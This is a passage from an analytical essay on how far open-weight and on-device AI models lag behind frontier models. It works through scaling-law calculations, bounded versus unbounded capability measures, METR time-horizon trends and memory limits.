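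Part of this disagreement comes from where the trend starts. DeepSeek released V3 and R1 less than a month apart, but V3, which doesn't reason at length, was almost ten months behind, while R1 was about four. A trend that starts with V3 will therefore look better for open-weight models than one that starts with R1.

Once the best closed models approach the maximum score on a benchmark, open-weight models catch up on it even if they are still behind on harder problems. SemiAnalysis therefore divides the history into eras and compares models on the benchmarks that mattered in each.

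The lag also depends on what a few developers decide to publish. In early December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the frontier on the index that Raschka used, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was about six months behind. If Chinese companies had not published their weights, the shortest possible lag for a laptop model would have been about twice as long.

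## What scaling laws predict about the gap

The measured lags go back only to 2023, which is too short a record to show where they are heading. Scaling laws offer another way to estimate this. If loss falls predictably as compute grows, we can calculate how a developer with little money should fare against one with a lot. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) does this and concludes that the gap eventually closes, although the same calculation implies that the lag keeps growing.

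### A fixed budget against a growing one

The calculation uses Chinchilla's scaling law in the form it takes when a developer balances model size and data well:

L(C) = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

C is the training compute in FLOP, and 1.7 is the loss that no model can remove. One developer trains a "meek" model on a fixed budget of $1,000. A frontier developer also starts with $1,000 but multiplies its budget by 3.57 every year. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, both start with 10²⁰ FLOP.

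Both also benefit from cheaper chips, which give 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, and from better methods, which make each operation 2.8 times as effective. The fixed-budget model's effective compute therefore grows 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92-fold a year, and the frontier model's grows 3.92 × 3.57 = 14-fold. Subtracting one loss from the other gives:

gap after t years = 0.85 × (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

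The 0.85 is the removable loss that both models start with.

| Years | Frontier's compute advantage | Removable loss, fixed budget | Removable loss, frontier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.6-fold | 0.688 | 0.565 | 0.123 |
| 3.3 | 70-fold | 0.419 | 0.217 | 0.202 |
| 5 | 580-fold | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 |
| 10 | 340,000-fold | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |
| 20 | 110-billion-fold | 0.012 | under 0.001 | 0.012 |

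At first the frontier model pulls ahead, because its loss falls faster. After a few years it has little removable loss left, so further spending hardly helps, while the fixed-budget model still has plenty to gain from cheaper chips and better methods. Setting the derivative of the gap to zero gives the time of the peak:

peak = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (0.155 × ln 3.57) = 3.3 years

The formula does not depend on the starting budget. It measures time from when that budget was last enough to train a frontier model. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 for roughly $25,000 to $50,000, so for a budget of that size the gap should have peaked in the early to mid-2020s.

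The fixed-budget model takes ln 14 / ln 3.92 = 1.93 times as long as the frontier to reach any given loss. It matches the frontier of year 5 in year 9.7 and the frontier of year 10 in year 19.3, so the lag doubles from 4.7 years to 9.3 while the gap shrinks over the same period.

### How much the exponent matters

Kaplan's scaling law has a smaller exponent, 0.057 instead of 0.155. With this exponent, the formula puts the gap's peak at 9.1 years (the paper gives about 10). The smaller exponent delays the peak without changing its height, which is still 24% of the removable loss that the models started with. By then, the frontier developer has a 100,000-fold compute advantage instead of a 70-fold one. For GPT-2's budget, the peak would come around 2028.

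The larger exponent is better supported, because Kaplan's result came partly from small models and a poorly chosen training schedule. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce and those built from small models unreliable. The paper also gives the formula for the compute exponent, αβ/(α + β), where α and β are the exponents for model size and data. With Epoch AI's refitted values for Chinchilla, the compute exponent is about 0.18, and the peak moves to 2.9 years.

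Faster progress in methods also makes the gap peak sooner. If methods improve tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guessed, instead of 2.8-fold, the gap peaks after 2 years. Gundlach and colleagues also modelled the frontier developer's growth slowing or stopping after five years. This made little difference, because by then extra compute improved models very little.

### What a gap in loss means

A small difference in loss could still matter a great deal. One way to measure it is by how much text an ideal observer, who sees the probabilities both models assign, would need to tell which model is better. With a 5% chance of error, the paper's formula gives about 13 tokens at the peak and about 220 after 20 years. The observer could therefore tell even the "converged" models apart within a page, although a human reader would need far more text.

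Gundlach and colleagues also converted loss into MMLU scores by fitting an S-shaped curve. The gap in scores starts small, grows and then closes. If a task requires several correct answers in a row, the frontier model keeps its advantage for longer. The size of the advantage is less informative, because none of the models in the data scored above 80%. The fitted curve therefore levels off near 80%, which limits the predicted success rate on a task requiring five correct answers to about 0.8⁵, or 33%.

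The argument is less certain to apply to models trained by reinforcement learning or on synthetic data. It relies on a scaling law that describes how well a model predicts a fixed body of human text. A model that learns from its own attempts can go beyond that text, and nobody knows whether it faces the same diminishing returns.

### The data at fixed price and at fixed size

Gundlach and colleagues compared the prediction with MMLU-Pro scores from Artificial Analysis and found that the gap narrowed at a fixed price. The best model costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens was furthest behind the best model overall in 2023 and 2024, then came much closer.

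The gap didn't clearly narrow at a fixed number of parameters. The paper calls the data inconclusive and says the gap seems to have been constant or growing. It describes this as consistent with its model, which counts from 2023 for models with 7 billion parameters and therefore has the gap peaking around 2027. That starting year looks too late, because GPT-3 was already 25 times as large in 2020. If the count starts in 2019 or 2020, the gap should have been narrowing since about 2023.

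The result at a fixed size is more relevant to a laptop. The price per token can fall because of cheaper chips, thinner margins or a sparser model, but none of these reduces the memory a model needs.

### Bounded and unbounded measures

The narrowing at a fixed price is also weaker evidence than it looks. No model can score above 100% on MMLU-Pro, so the gap has to shrink once the leaders get close to the top. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up whose authors include all three from the original paper, addresses this problem. It asks which measures of capability let a developer with a fixed budget catch up if both developers' effective compute grows exponentially, but at different rates.

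The gap closes in the long run on any bounded measure, because both models approach the same upper limit. On an unbounded measure, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, where C is compute (given mild conditions on how smoothly the measure grows).

The boundary lies at log log C because a measure that grows this way ends up with a permanent gap. If compute grows 14-fold a year, its logarithm rises by ln 14 each year. For the fixed-budget model, the logarithm rises by ln 3.92 each year, so the ratio of the two logarithms settles at 1.93. Taking the logarithm again turns that constant ratio into a constant difference, ln 1.93 = 0.66.

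Almost no useful measure grows as slowly as log log C, which gains a fixed amount each time compute is squared, for example from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰ FLOP and then to 10⁸⁰. In practice, if a measure has no ceiling, a developer with a fixed budget will probably not close the gap on it.

The paper's main example is a pair of software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be right as often as possible within that interval. The other wants the agent to handle the longest possible task at a tolerable error rate. Suppose every task is a series of steps, each with the same chance of error. The longest task that a model completes half the time then has this many steps:

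n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − error rate) ≈ 0.69 / error rate

The table compares a small model with a frontier model that makes a tenth as many errors, before and after each model's errors fall by a factor of ten.

| | Error rate per step | Success on a 10-step task | Longest task at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, before | 1% | 90.4% | 69 steps |
| Frontier model, before | 0.1% | 99.0% | 693 steps |
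| Small model, after | 0.1% | 99.0% | 693 steps |
| Frontier model, after | 0.01% | 99.9% | 6,931 steps |

The gap in accuracy on short tasks falls from 8.6 percentage points to 0.9, so engineers who only need accuracy on short tasks will soon stop caring which model they use. But for engineers who need long tasks, the gap in the length of task the models can complete grows from 624 steps to 6,238.

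Many benchmarks have an unbounded counterpart of this kind. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, but the number of nines in it (99%, 99.9% and so on) can grow without limit. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. In chess, the chance of beating a human champion can't exceed 100% either, and any cheap smartphone now wins, but a measure of playing strength can keep rising as engines beat one another. The ECI also has no ceiling, and the closely related score in the "Rosetta Stone" paper rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute. On such a scale, a developer with a fixed budget falls further behind every year.

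For some purposes, neither kind of measure is right. If a contract goes to whichever model scores highest, a tiny lead is worth as much as a large one. If a capability becomes dangerous above some threshold, as with software that helps novices reproduce an attack, the size of the frontier models' lead matters less than how long small models take to reach it.

Convergence can also take a long time. Fogelson and colleagues start both developers at GPT-4's level in March 2023 and assume the fixed-budget model advances at 55% of the frontier's speed. With their constants, the gap in success on one-hour tasks peaks at about 34 percentage points in late 2026 and falls to about 1 by 2035. Over the same period, the gap in task length grows from under 6 hours to about 120,000 hours. They describe these as stylized estimates, and frontier models are already ahead of them. Their trend has the frontier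 at tasks of about 3 hours in February 2026, but Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, could handle tasks of an estimated 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

### What a constant lag does to task length

Those task lengths come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define a model's 50% time horizon as the time that people typically need for tasks the model completes half the time. The frontier's horizon has grown exponentially, which makes the effect of a constant lag easy to calculate. If the horizon doubles every d months and small models are L months behind, a small model today has the horizon that the frontier had L months ago:

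small model's share of the frontier's horizon = 2^(−L/d)

The share stays the same for as long as the lag and the doubling time do. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times, depending on the starting year:

| Period | Doubling time | Share with a 6-month lag | Share with a 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 52% | 28% |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 38% | 14% |
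| Since 2024 | 89 days | 24% | 6% |

Models that run on gaming cards were about a year behind the frontier in early 2026. The next table assumes that this lag holds and that the frontier time horizon was 12 hours in February 2026 and doubles every 131 days. The success rates are based on METR's finding that a model's 50% horizon is about five times as long as its 80% horizon.

| | February 2026 | February 2027 | February 2028 |
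|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier's horizon | 12 hours | 83 hours | 571 hours |
| Small model's horizon | 1.7 hours | 12 hours | 83 hours |
| Difference | 10 hours | 71 hours | 488 hours |
| Frontier's success on one-hour tasks | 89.5% | 97.8% | 99.6% |
| Small model's success on one-hour tasks | 61.7% | 89.5% | 97.8% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 27.8 | 8.3 | 1.8 |

So even if the lag stays constant, small models catch up on one-hour tasks while falling hundreds of hours behind in the length of task they can handle. Someone who sees only one of these trends could easily conclude that the lag is changing.

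METR's estimates allow a rough check of the first column. A year before Opus 4.6, the frontier model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of 60 minutes. That is 8% of Opus 4.6's 12 hours, which falls between the shares implied by the two faster doubling times. The small model's row is based only on calculation because METR's estimates don't include an on-device model.

The 14% share depends on the doubling time of the horizons, not on their absolute lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that systematic errors in the human completion times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% change in the doubling time would put the share between 12% and 17%.

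Two other problems are harder to dismiss. First, equal multiples of task length are not equally difficult. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The relationship between length and difficulty is more regular above 30 minutes, where the example lies, but there are few very long tasks to test it on. Second, METR's own researchers, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

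Benchmarks may also exaggerate the growth. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), the task lengths estimated from METR's trend are 33 times as long as those that models complete reliably inside OpenAI, and the horizon there grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend predicts. Slower growth would make a constant lag matter less. If the horizon for real work doubled only once a year, a model one year behind the frontier could handle tasks half as long as a frontier model could.

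### Memory limits and budget limits

Large companies train most on-device models and spend more on them with each generation, while the memory of the devices hardly grows. A fixed training budget therefore describes these models poorly. Meta trained Llama 3 on over ten times as many tokens as the first Llama, which came out 14 months earlier. For a model of the same size, that means training compute grew faster than the frontier's trend.

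The measured lags also suggest, though not decisively, that on-device models have not been held to a fixed budget. Seen from any given date, the lag of a fixed-budget model grows by almost six months a year, so it should have grown by about a year between spring 2024 and spring 2026. On GPQA Diamond, the lag of gaming-card models grew by three months at most. On the ECI, it grew by three to nine months between late 2024 and early 2026. A fixed budget would have added about seven months over that period, so the ECI record can't rule one out, though it leaves out many small models.

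Unlike a budget limit, a memory limit can make the lag infinite if methods don't improve. In Chinchilla's law, a model's size adds a penalty to its loss that no amount of training data can remove. In Epoch AI's refitted version, the penalty is 0.114 for 27 billion parameters, about what fits on a card with 24 gigabytes of memory. A developer using the same methods but free to choose any model size would need about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of GPT-4's estimated training compute, to match a model of that size trained on unlimited data. With more compute, the developer could train a model that the small one would never match.

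Real models of that size matched GPT-4 on science questions in 2024, so better methods must have raised what a given number of parameters can do. Those methods haven't improved small models' recall of obscure facts. The gap on a test of such facts stays open because a model with too little memory to hold them has a lower maximum score than the frontier model. The theorem that gaps on bounded tests close doesn't apply here, because it assumes that a model's score depends only on its effective compute.

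Gundlach and colleagues also modeled a user with a fixed budget for running models. They assumed that the effective model size a user can afford grows ninefold a year, in line with falling prices. A well-balanced model needs training compute in proportion to the square of its size, so the user's effective compute grows 9² × 2.8 = 227-fold a year, compared with 14-fold at the frontier. Under these assumptions, the user can soon run the frontier model itself. That may be roughly true of someone who pays per token, because many customers share a server that holds the whole model, but a laptop would have to hold the entire terabyte-sized model by itself.

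### Why the lag could be steady, and what would break it

For the lag to stay constant, the small model's effective compute has to grow as fast as the frontier's, which is 14-fold a year in this example. Shared methods and cheaper chips supply a factor of 3.92, so the remaining factor of 3.57 has to come from other sources.

Growing training budgets are the simplest source. If a company always uses 1% of its training compute on its laptop model, that model's compute grows as fast as the company's total. Distillation ties the small model's progress more directly to the frontier's, since developers can use each new large model to train the next small one. A roughly steady lag is plausible, but an exactly constant one would be a coincidence, because the scaling laws don't guarantee that these sources add up to 3.57.

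The extra compute also has to keep improving a model that can't get larger. More text won't help for much longer. Under the refitted law, limited data adds only 0.032 to the loss of a model with 27 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, while limited size adds 0.114. Further gains have to come mostly from better data, distillation and reinforcement learning. If those gains run out before devices get more memory, the lag will grow.

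The gap would also grow if frontier developers gained more from new methods than everyone else. Fogelson and colleagues point out that methods which work better at larger scale have the same effect as faster growth in frontier spending. Companies can also keep their methods secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

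If frontier spending grew more slowly, the lag would grow more slowly too. If frontier budgets stopped growing, a model with a fixed budget would improve as fast as the frontier, and its lag would stop growing. A small model with a growing budget would catch up, unless its size prevented it.

So far there are more signs of the frontier speeding up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's finding that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 has been about twice as fast as in the year and a half before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Suppose the whole frontier doubled its speed in October 2025 while small models, a year behind, kept their old pace. The gap on an unbounded measure such as the ECI would start to widen at once. The lag would stay at one year until October 2026, because small models would still be catching up with frontier models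 from before the speedup, and would then grow by six months a year.
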